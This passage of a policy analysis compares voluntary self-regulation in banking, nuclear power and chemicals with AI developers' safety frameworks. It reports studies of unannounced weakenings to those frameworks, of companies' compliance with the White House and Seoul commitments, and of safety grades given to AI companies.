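The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme. It aimed to get banks to cut the emissions linked to their loans and investments and to help the economy reach net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

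It came apart in less than a year:

- **November 2024.** Donald Trump won the US presidential election on a promise to expand oil and gas production.
- **December 2024 to January 2025.** Goldman Sachs left on 6 December. By 7 January the other five of the six largest American banks had followed.
- **Early 2025.** The departures spread to Canada, as ESG Dive (2025) reported.
- **April 2025.** The alliance gave its members more flexible guidance, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025).
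- **August 2025.** After more large banks had left, the alliance suspended its work and called a vote on its future, as Grogan-Fenn (2025) recounts in *Zeroing Out*.
- **3 October 2025.** Members voted to end the alliance. Its guidance stayed online for any bank that wanted it.

Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reported that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership in the alliance broke competition law. This reversed the usual political motive, because the pledge itself had become a legal risk. The lawmakers' campaign would count as regulatory capture only if an industry that stood to gain, such as oil and gas, had brought it about.

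The speed of the American departures suggests that the banks were copying one another, but all six faced the same change of government, and each might have left without the others' example. The later exits are better evidence of copying. The alliance also lost major members in Canada and the United Kingdom, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*. American politicians had less power over those banks, though they had some, because the largest Canadian and British banks also do business in the United States.

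Softer rules didn't save the alliance, probably because banks wanted to escape membership itself. A sister group for investment managers survived by loosening its rules further. It suspended its work in January 2025, after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, had left. In October it dropped its central requirement, that members align their portfolios with net zero by 2050, as Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reported.

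Several banks that left the alliance said they would keep their own climate targets, but a bank can revise its own target without anyone else's agreement. Wells Fargo left the alliance in December 2024 and in February 2025 abandoned its goal of net-zero lending by 2050. In October 2025, the TPI Centre reported in *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* that the banks it assessed had made little progress or weakened their climate action. It found that 61 per cent had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change. These findings don't show that the alliance's collapse weakened banks' climate action, since the banks may have been doing little while they were members.

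### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and inspect plants, as it still does.

Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the position of nuclear companies after Three Mile Island, when each knew that another bad accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

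The institute used that fear to put peer pressure on executives. Its inspection teams include engineers from other companies, and it shows plants' grades to the assembled chief executives. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face peers whose companies would suffer if that plant had an accident. The Chemical Manufacturers Association also relied on embarrassment, but its members graded themselves, so a poor performer could avoid most of it.

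The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also backed the institute. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice passed its findings about a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored the institute therefore risked federal action as well as its colleagues' disapproval.

King and Lenox add that the institute had fewer companies to watch than Responsible Care did, and that government regulation had reduced competition among them. An electricity company with a local monopoly doesn't lose customers when it shuts a reactor for repairs, and regulators often let it pass the cost on in its prices, so it can pay for safety measures even if other companies don't.

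Rees's explanation is persuasive, but it comes from a single industry with no comparison group. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement in safety was due to the institute. Serious accidents are also too rare for a few decades without one to be conclusive.

### Who left first, and what followed

| Programme | First to leave | What the others did | Threat of law |
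|---|---|---|---|
| Liquor advertising ban | Seagram, a leading distiller | The trade body freed every member about five months later | Had weakened by 1996; rose after the breach, but no federal ban passed |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Goldman Sachs | The other large US banks left within about a month, then banks elsewhere | Membership itself became a legal risk |
| Nuclear institute | Nobody | Stayed, and put pressure on poor performers | Remained high |
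| Responsible Care | No wave of departures | Most stayed, whether or not they cut pollution | A reason to join, but little outside checking of members |

In both programmes that collapsed, a large and prominent member left first, whereas people usually picture free riding as a small firm relying on the efforts of big ones. A small firm's exit would have attracted little attention and left the pledge in place. A leading firm's exit signals to the other members that the pledge no longer offers much protection, and it reduces the pledge's public value.

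Seagram's case also shows that testing whether firms withdraw when competitors close in depends on who counts as a competitor. Seagram was a leader among distillers and had no obvious need to abandon their shared commitment, but distillers as a group were falling behind brewers. The test therefore has to include competitors that never made the commitment. For an American AI company, these might be foreign developers or firms that give their models away.

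The threat of law varied roughly as the theory predicts. It stayed high in the nuclear industry, where self-regulation lasted, and was weak or worked in the opposite direction in the two programmes that ended. But if the threat were the whole explanation, the distillers should have restored their ban when politicians objected to its repeal, and they did not. Either they doubted that Congress could pass a law that would survive in court, or competition from beer and wine mattered more to them by then.

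Responsible Care had no comparable wave of departures because members who did little faced no penalty for staying. King and Lenox found few signs that the kinds of firms joining or leaving changed over time. The case fits decoupling better than competition or capture, since the firms publicly kept the policy while their pollution fell no faster than other firms'. The vanished climate targets are similar. In both cases, counting only the firms that openly repeal a promise would miss most of the withdrawals.

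These histories are also a biased sample. People remember the liquor ban and the banking alliance because they ended dramatically, and the nuclear institute because it is the standard example of success. The cases can illustrate how a pledge breaks down, but not how often this happens.

### From thousands of plants to a dozen developers

Few companies build the most advanced AI models, and in that respect they are closer to the nuclear operators than to the banking alliance. Members of a small group can monitor each other more easily, and each member's restraint matters more, but each exit also does more damage. When Goldman Sachs left, more than a hundred banks remained in the alliance. If one of four leading AI developers drops a safeguard, the other three may conclude that the commitment has already failed.

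The nuclear institute is nevertheless a poor guide to what AI companies could do alone. Its members barely competed, had the backing of a powerful regulator, and had just seen how an accident at one plant could hurt the others. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and they made their first safety commitments before any AI disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island or Bhopal. Inspections of each plant by outsiders who report to a regulator are the part of the nuclear model that could transfer most easily, because they don't depend on good relations between firms.

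Speed is another difference between AI and these earlier industries. The ban on liquor commercials survived for nearly half a century, and Responsible Care took sixteen years to move from self-assessment to compulsory certification. Anthropic's pause pledge lasted less than two and a half years. A programme that takes a decade to find and correct its weaknesses may be good enough for reducing chemical waste, but it would be far too slow for models that developers replace several times a year.

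The emissions study applies more narrowly to AI companies, which face the same incentive. If journalists and investors reward the announcement and don't check the outcome, a company can gain from making a promise that it doesn't expect to keep. But the share of climate targets that vanished, 31 per cent, is a poor guide to how many AI safety promises will. A climate target has a number and a due date, while many AI promises apply only if a model reaches some level of ability, so outsiders may not know when a promise has fallen due. AI companies also get far more press attention than most firms with emissions targets, and the study associated attention with better results.

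The greatest obstacle is measurement. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because the law made every large chemical plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent public record of how dangerous each company's models are or how well its safeguards work. Only about a dozen developers have safety frameworks, too few for a regression to separate a programme's effect from the characteristics of the firms that join it. Researchers have had to start with what is public, mostly the text of the frameworks and the changes between versions.

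## Evidence from comparing versions of AI safety frameworks

Outsiders can compare two versions of a safety framework to find which promises changed. They can then compare those changes with the company's own account of the revision to find any the company didn't mention.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has made the most thorough comparison of versions of AI safety frameworks. Zhu calls a material change a "silent revision" if the developer's published account doesn't identify it. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence.

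### Collecting the versions

Zhu gathered the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, from Anthropic's first policy in September 2023 to its version 3.4 in July 2026. The collection contains 43 framework files and nine companion documents, plus the changelogs and announcements that came with each revision. Some files came from the Internet Archive because the companies no longer hosted them.

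Each retrieved file has a SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters calculated from its contents. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, so two researchers can confirm that they are reading the same document. Version numbers can't guarantee this, because companies had replaced nine files with altered text under the same label. Most of the differences were trivial, but by late March 2025 Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the scope of its version 1.1, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable existing ones.

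Seven of the twelve developers had published more than one version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 12 of these pairs for the main results. Most of the others were revisions for which Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion.

### Tracing each promise to its successor

The unit of analysis is a single commitment, meaning any statement that commits a company to a practice, whether the company says it "must" or only "may" follow it. A present-tense statement such as "we test every model" counts as a firm commitment because policy documents usually express standing rules this way.

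For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer one that covered the same matter, even if the company had moved or renumbered it. Zhu then coded the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as added.

If a company promises to test for risks "including" cyberattacks and later deletes "cyberattacks", the change counts as material because the list defined what the company would test for. The same deletion is not material if the list began with "for example". A commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as weakened, which makes weakening look more common. Zhu also reports the results without these mixed cases.

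The last step is to read only the company's account of the revision and check whether a reader could learn from it that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026 includes examples of all three answers.

| Code | What a reader learns from the company's account | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The commitment changed, and in which direction | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training until required security was in place |
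| Partly announced | Something changed in this area | Anthropic gave a new schedule for risk reports but didn't mention dropping the rule that a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training scale, triggered a full assessment |
| Silent | Nothing | Anthropic dropped its promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |

### Calculating the silent revision rate

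Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, P the number partly announced and S the number that are silent. Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

The strict rate counts a vaguely mentioned change as unannounced, and the lenient rate does not. Of the 86 changes in Anthropic's version 3.0 revision (M = 86), the company announced 28, partly announced 31 and left out 27. The strict rate is therefore (27 + 31) / 86, or 67 per cent, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86, or 31 per cent. The gap of 36 percentage points consists of the partly announced changes, which a reader could find only by comparing the two versions.

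Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words but did not list many of the smaller changes. In it, the company argued openly for the most important change, giving up its pause pledge. Stelling and colleagues, whose comparison of frameworks overlapped with the revision, correctly cite the account as an example of a company explaining itself at length.

Across the eight revisions for which companies published an account, the strict rate was 64 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69) and the lenient rate was 30 per cent (26 to 35). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because these intervals treat every change as independent, and changes made in the same revision are not.

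| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
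| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

xAI has never published an account of a revision, so it has no rate and doesn't affect the averages. Counting all 88 of its changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent.

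The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. If a company loosens three related rules and announces only one of the changes, two changes count as silent, whereas treating all three as a single change would make it an announced one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

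Longer accounts weren't much more complete. Revisions with more items in the company's list of changes tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58), and word count was more weakly correlated with the rate (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to measure either relationship precisely. OpenAI listed twelve items for 42 material changes, and Microsoft listed six for 21. Microsoft had gone from discussing possible improvements every six months to doing so at least every twelve, which it described only as "adjusting the update cadence".

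A redline avoids these omissions. Zhu checked Anthropic's redline for the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. Two of the five appeared in neither of Anthropic's two written summaries of that revision. But a redline also marks every trivial edit, so the reader has to work out which edits matter and whether they loosen the policy. Anthropic has published redlines for five of the eight revisions in the collection, but not for the version 3.0 rewrite, its largest.

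### Which way the commitments moved

Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 existing commitments and strengthened 77, so 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments made them less binding (confidence interval 70 to 80 per cent). Leaving out the mixed cases lowers the share to 70 per cent. Leaving out any one company gives a share between 67 and 78 per cent.

That figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If we include them, slightly under half of all material changes were weakenings, removals or relocations. Both counts give every commitment equal weight, so a new promise to hold an annual meeting would offset a deleted promise to pause. We therefore cannot conclude from the 75 per cent alone that frameworks have lost most of their force, or from the additions that they have kept it.

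Three of the twelve revisions went against the trend, strengthening more existing commitments than they weakened. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 strengthened ten commitments from version 3.0 and weakened six. xAI's December 2025 revision strengthened three and weakened one. Meta's 2026 rewrite strengthened 13, weakened 11 and added 57. One of the 11 changed substantially. For models that reach its "high" risk threshold, Meta replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations", and it listed the change in its changelog.

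Several revisions weakened commitments by replacing a number with a judgement. xAI had promised to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, but in June 2026 it replaced that threshold with a general criterion of acceptable risk. Naver dropped its goal of testing systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Without a number, outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a company is keeping its commitment.

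For example, Anthropic silently weakened its pause pledge well before giving it up. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, replaced the original promise to pause or delay with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if level 3 safeguards weren't ready. The chief executive and another officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance as those safeguards. Anthropic still promised to pause training in some circumstances, but Zhu found no mention of the looser general rule in its changelog.

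### Do companies hide the weakenings?

Under the strict definition, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54). A gap this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time if all the changes were independent. Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings within seven of the eight revisions, the exception being Anthropic's first.

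Zhu thinks this pattern fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, since only decoupling predicts that companies will leave out loosened rules more often.

The evidence for decoupling is weaker than it appears from the two headline percentages. Under the lenient definition, 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings were silent, so the gap almost disappears. Companies were about equally likely to mention the area of a change whether they had weakened or strengthened the rule, but they were less likely to say that a rule had become looser than that one had become stricter.

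Much of the strict gap also comes from Google DeepMind. All 23 of its weakenings were silent or only partly announced, compared with 6 of its 17 strengthenings. Among the other companies, the figures from Zhu's counts are 65 per cent for weakenings and 59 per cent for strengthenings. The data are therefore better evidence about Google DeepMind's announcements than about the industry's, and they don't show why Google DeepMind's staff described the revisions as they did.

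### How far to trust the coding

Zhu used a Claude model to produce the first set of codes for all 710 rows of data, each with quotations from the texts. After checking that the quotations were genuine, Zhu reviewed 244 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, changing one. Three further sets of tests followed:

- **Repeating the work.** The same model coded everything three more times. The runs agreed closely with one another but less well with Zhu about which changes companies had announced, mainly because they used the "partly announced" code more freely.
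- **Coding the disputed rows blind.** Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any run had disagreed, then had new copies of the model code them without seeing the earlier answers. This left disagreements on 92 rows, and Zhu changed 37 of those.
- **Using other models.** Two different Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu about which changes were material, but not about how fully companies had announced them.

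The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

In the last test, one of the models disagreed with Zhu on about 24 per cent of the announcement codes, compared with roughly 59 per cent expected by chance. This gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 1 − 0.24 / 0.59, or 0.59, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

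Most of these disputes were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. They had little effect on the overall strict rate, which fell only from 67 to 64 per cent over the whole checking process. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent in that process, so it depends heavily on what counts as a mention. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is more secure, because the coders mostly agreed on the direction of change.

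No human other than Zhu coded the data. The models that coded it all came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, and followed a codebook Zhu wrote. Agreement among the models shows that they could apply the rules consistently, but related models may share the same misreadings. Zhu has released the texts and codes so that others can repeat the work.

Nobody has calculated a silent revision rate for other industries' policies, such as banks' climate policies or drug companies' testing rules, so 64 per cent could be typical of corporate policies in general. The texts also cannot show whether a company's internal practice changed.

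### What other readers found

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

These scores help interpret the counts of weakenings. Anthropic loosened more commitments than any other developer in Zhu's data, but it had also promised more to begin with. Its top score is based on passages from the policy Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so the score can't show how the current version compares. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they scored and score each new one.

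xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, which let them see how edits affected the scores. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils with responsibility for safety decisions, and in version 3.0 it referred only to an "appropriate governance function". It had also said it "will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, and now said it "may". Both changes lowered its scores. Zhu's coding agrees with these judgements, but this is not independent confirmation, because Zhu used several of the same passages as examples to guide the coding.

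OpenAI's April 2025 revision provides a better check, because readers criticised it long before Zhu's study. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to OpenAI dropping required safety tests for fine-tuned models (existing models given further training). Adler welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Zhu traced the change to a footnote stating that fine-tuned versions of lower-risk models ordinarily need no extra safety measures, and found no mention of it in OpenAI's list of changes. The blogger thezvi also warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the list was incomplete.

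The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to meet higher safety standards, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which continuously logs changes to companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Zhu notes that the log has no defined measure of whether a change was unannounced and no test of its reliability. It is useful for finding individual edits, but it can't show how common they are.

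The log covers pages outside the formal frameworks. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted several of its 2023 White House commitments from its transparency website. They included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Comparing versions of the website can't show whether Clark's assurance was accurate. If it was, the deletion made the commitments harder to find but didn't withdraw them.

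### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 is one of two sets of rules that now govern how companies revise their AI safety frameworks. It covers AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Fortune (2026). Within 30 days of materially modifying its framework, a company must provide a justification along with the modified version.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must attach a changelog to each update, describing how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

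Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong thing. Suppose the developer with the 99 per cent filter rule cuts the standard to 95 per cent and stops testing the filters before minor releases. It could write that it had "made safeguard requirements more flexible in light of experience". That sentence gives a reason and describes a general change, but readers wouldn't learn from it that either rule had been loosened. A list of changes would have to include both changes, give the old and new standards, and note that each is now weaker.

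Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. This should take little work, because the staff who edit a framework already have both versions. Companies could still comply in form only, by hiding a deleted safeguard among hundreds of marked edits or calling a weaker rule a clarification, so a regulator would need to check some of the lists against the texts. The AI Office is well placed to do this because it already receives every update from signatories.

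Anthropic voluntarily discloses some of its past commitments. It archives each goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap after completing or meaningfully changing it. The archived entry on automated attacks against Anthropic's own safeguards preserves the original wording, target date and stated level of confidence, so readers can compare the result with the original goal. The company is less open about its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion document that it wrote partly to meet the California law. The framework's changelog lists four versions, but Zhu could obtain only the latest, which makes the earlier entries impossible to verify.

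So far there is no sign that the California law has made companies' accounts more complete. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67 per cent for the five after it. The two groups of revisions come mostly from different companies, so this comparison can't show what effect the law had.

Neither duty clearly covers a company that changes how it interprets a rule. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI rejected this reading, but called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report (Fortune, 2026). Zhu's method would record no revision, because the framework's text stayed the same and the study excludes reports on individual models. SB 53 doesn't define "material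 modification", so it is unclear whether such a clarification counts as one.

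## Whether companies kept their promises, and what breaking them cost

To find out whether a company does what it says, researchers have to compare its promises with its conduct, or at least with what it has published about its conduct. Comparing versions of its safety framework can't show this.

### The White House commitments

The most detailed check of this kind covers the 2023 White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they split the commitment on outside reporting of faults into two indicators: whether the company offered bounties or prizes for finding unsafe behaviour, and whether its existing rewards for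 finding software bugs covered its AI systems.

The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, the text doesn't explain what would count as "protecting children".

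The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple came last with four (13 per cent).

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
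| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The last row has two figures because the paper scores Palantir, a data analysis company, at zero in one place and 100 per cent in another. Either way, protecting model weights was the weakest area. The score for marking AI-made content is high partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

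Companies kept their promises best when doing so also served their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government risk information beyond what they published, by letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The pattern was similar in Responsible Care, where membership reduced accidents but not emissions.

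The scores depend on what companies published, so they don't show that the average company broke half its promises. A developer could protect its weights very well and still score zero for security if it published nothing about how. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish proof of what they did, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The need for secrecy only partly excuses the missing evidence, since for each security indicator at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Some promises also made little sense for the firms that signed them, since companies that mostly don't build models have few weights to protect.

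The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues took the companies' documents at face value and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

We also can't tell from the scores whether the pledge changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. That would be self-selection again, but with the better performers joining first, whereas Responsible Care had attracted the heavier polluters.

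### Deadlines missed after Seoul

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, each signatory made a publicly verifiable promise to publish a safety framework and, as the law firm Freshfields noted, to release details of its risk thresholds before the summit in France in early 2025.

By March 2025, a month after that summit, 12 of the 20 organisations that had signed by then had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. xAI's was only a draft. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung's document covered only AI that runs on its devices.

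Little had changed eight months later, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the 20 as having failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories. The eight could still comply late, but they had no obvious reason to hurry because the Seoul text set no penalty.

Publishing a framework on time was also only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025) examined the original sixteen signatories just after the deadline and found that most had fallen short on at least one component, including Meta, which had published a framework. It counted any missing component as a failure, so its result is compatible with METR's longer list of published frameworks.

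It is much harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to check, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to doing so. Even a reviewer with full access would struggle with some frameworks because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, many of the commitments are too vague to tell whether a company has kept them.

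### Late and missing safety reports

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became the best-known test of the Seoul transparency promises. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of both the White House and Seoul commitments.

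Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. The card did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added that there had been outside testers, but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, called the delay a violation of the "spirit" of the first Seoul commitment.

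In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter organised by PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. Google has also said that the institute received the model only after the March release. If so, the institute's tests could not have informed the decision to release it.

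The complaint about outside testers is stronger than the complaint about the delay. Signatories had promised to disclose whether organisations such as government institutes took part in testing, and the first card did not include this information. The complaint about the delay is more arguable because Google called the early versions "experimental" and "preview" releases and said it would publish its full technical report with the final version. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to commit to a timetable for its reports.

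A company that decides a preview doesn't count as deployment would be reinterpreting an unchanged rule, which is called conversion. OpenAI relied on a different distinction in 2025, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI argued that its reasoning models did better on many tests. The description may have been fair, but the company alone decided which of its models the promise covered.

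Nolan adds that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. Three leading developers drew similar criticism within a few months, as one would expect if competition were shortening the time between finishing a model and selling it. Reporters may also have started looking for missing documents after the Gemini launch.

### The AI Safety Index

Broader assessments consider such lapses alongside a company's other conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing.

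The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent a questionnaire to all nine companies, five of which returned it. A panel of seven outside experts graded the companies against fixed standards. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

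| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Previous grade, winter 2025 | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.88 | D− | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F |

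Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI's score fell 0.02 short of a C+, yet one sentence of the institute's report gives it that grade. The institute had also added two indicators and one panellist since the winter, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct did not. The index does establish that Mistral and Z.ai, which had both promised at Seoul to publish frameworks, still had none about sixteen months after the deadline.

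The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Individual reviewers wrote that Anthropic had gone from promising a pause to considering one, depending on what its competitors did, and that OpenAI's new framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently. They also wrote that Google had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid.

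Comparisons of the texts support this for at least Anthropic and Meta. But the finding is about wording, and the panel did not identify a company that had reached a threshold at which it had promised the public to pause and then continued anyway.

These companies were calling for restraint at the same time. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option to slow or pause development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three wanted competitors in several countries, including China, to stop simultaneously on terms everyone could verify. A firm that feared holding back alone would ask for these terms. But the proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and those gaps would also suit a firm that wanted a way out.

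The publisher is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panellists share its concerns. Some of this directly affects the scores. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models for others to download and adapt, because their customers add the safety controls themselves.

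These two indicators are too few to explain the large gap between Anthropic and Mistral. A bigger problem for using one assessment to confirm another is that they share sources. The index takes its indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study, and also uses its evidence. Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relies mainly on what companies publish and can't verify it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank highest in both assessments, perhaps because they are the most careful, but also because they publish the most.

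### What a breach has to cost

People have reason to trust a pledge if breaking it would hurt the company. The developer in the original example pays $10 million a year to keep its testing pledge and gets back $12 million in reputation and avoided regulation. It would not repeal the pledge openly, because it would lose 12 to save 10. It might, however, stop testing and tell nobody. A secret breach pays if

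chance of getting caught × (benefits of the pledge + penalty) < cost of the pledge.

Suppose a developer saves $10 million by breaking a commitment, loses benefits worth $12 million if outsiders notice, and has a one-in-four chance of being noticed. With no further penalty, the breach costs it an expected 0.25 × 12 = $3 million, far less than it saves. To deter the breach, the penalty would have to reach $28 million, since 0.25 × (12 + 28) = 10. If outside inspections raised the chance of detection to one in two, a penalty of $8 million would be enough. Inspections and penalties can therefore partly replace each other, and AI companies have so far faced little of either.

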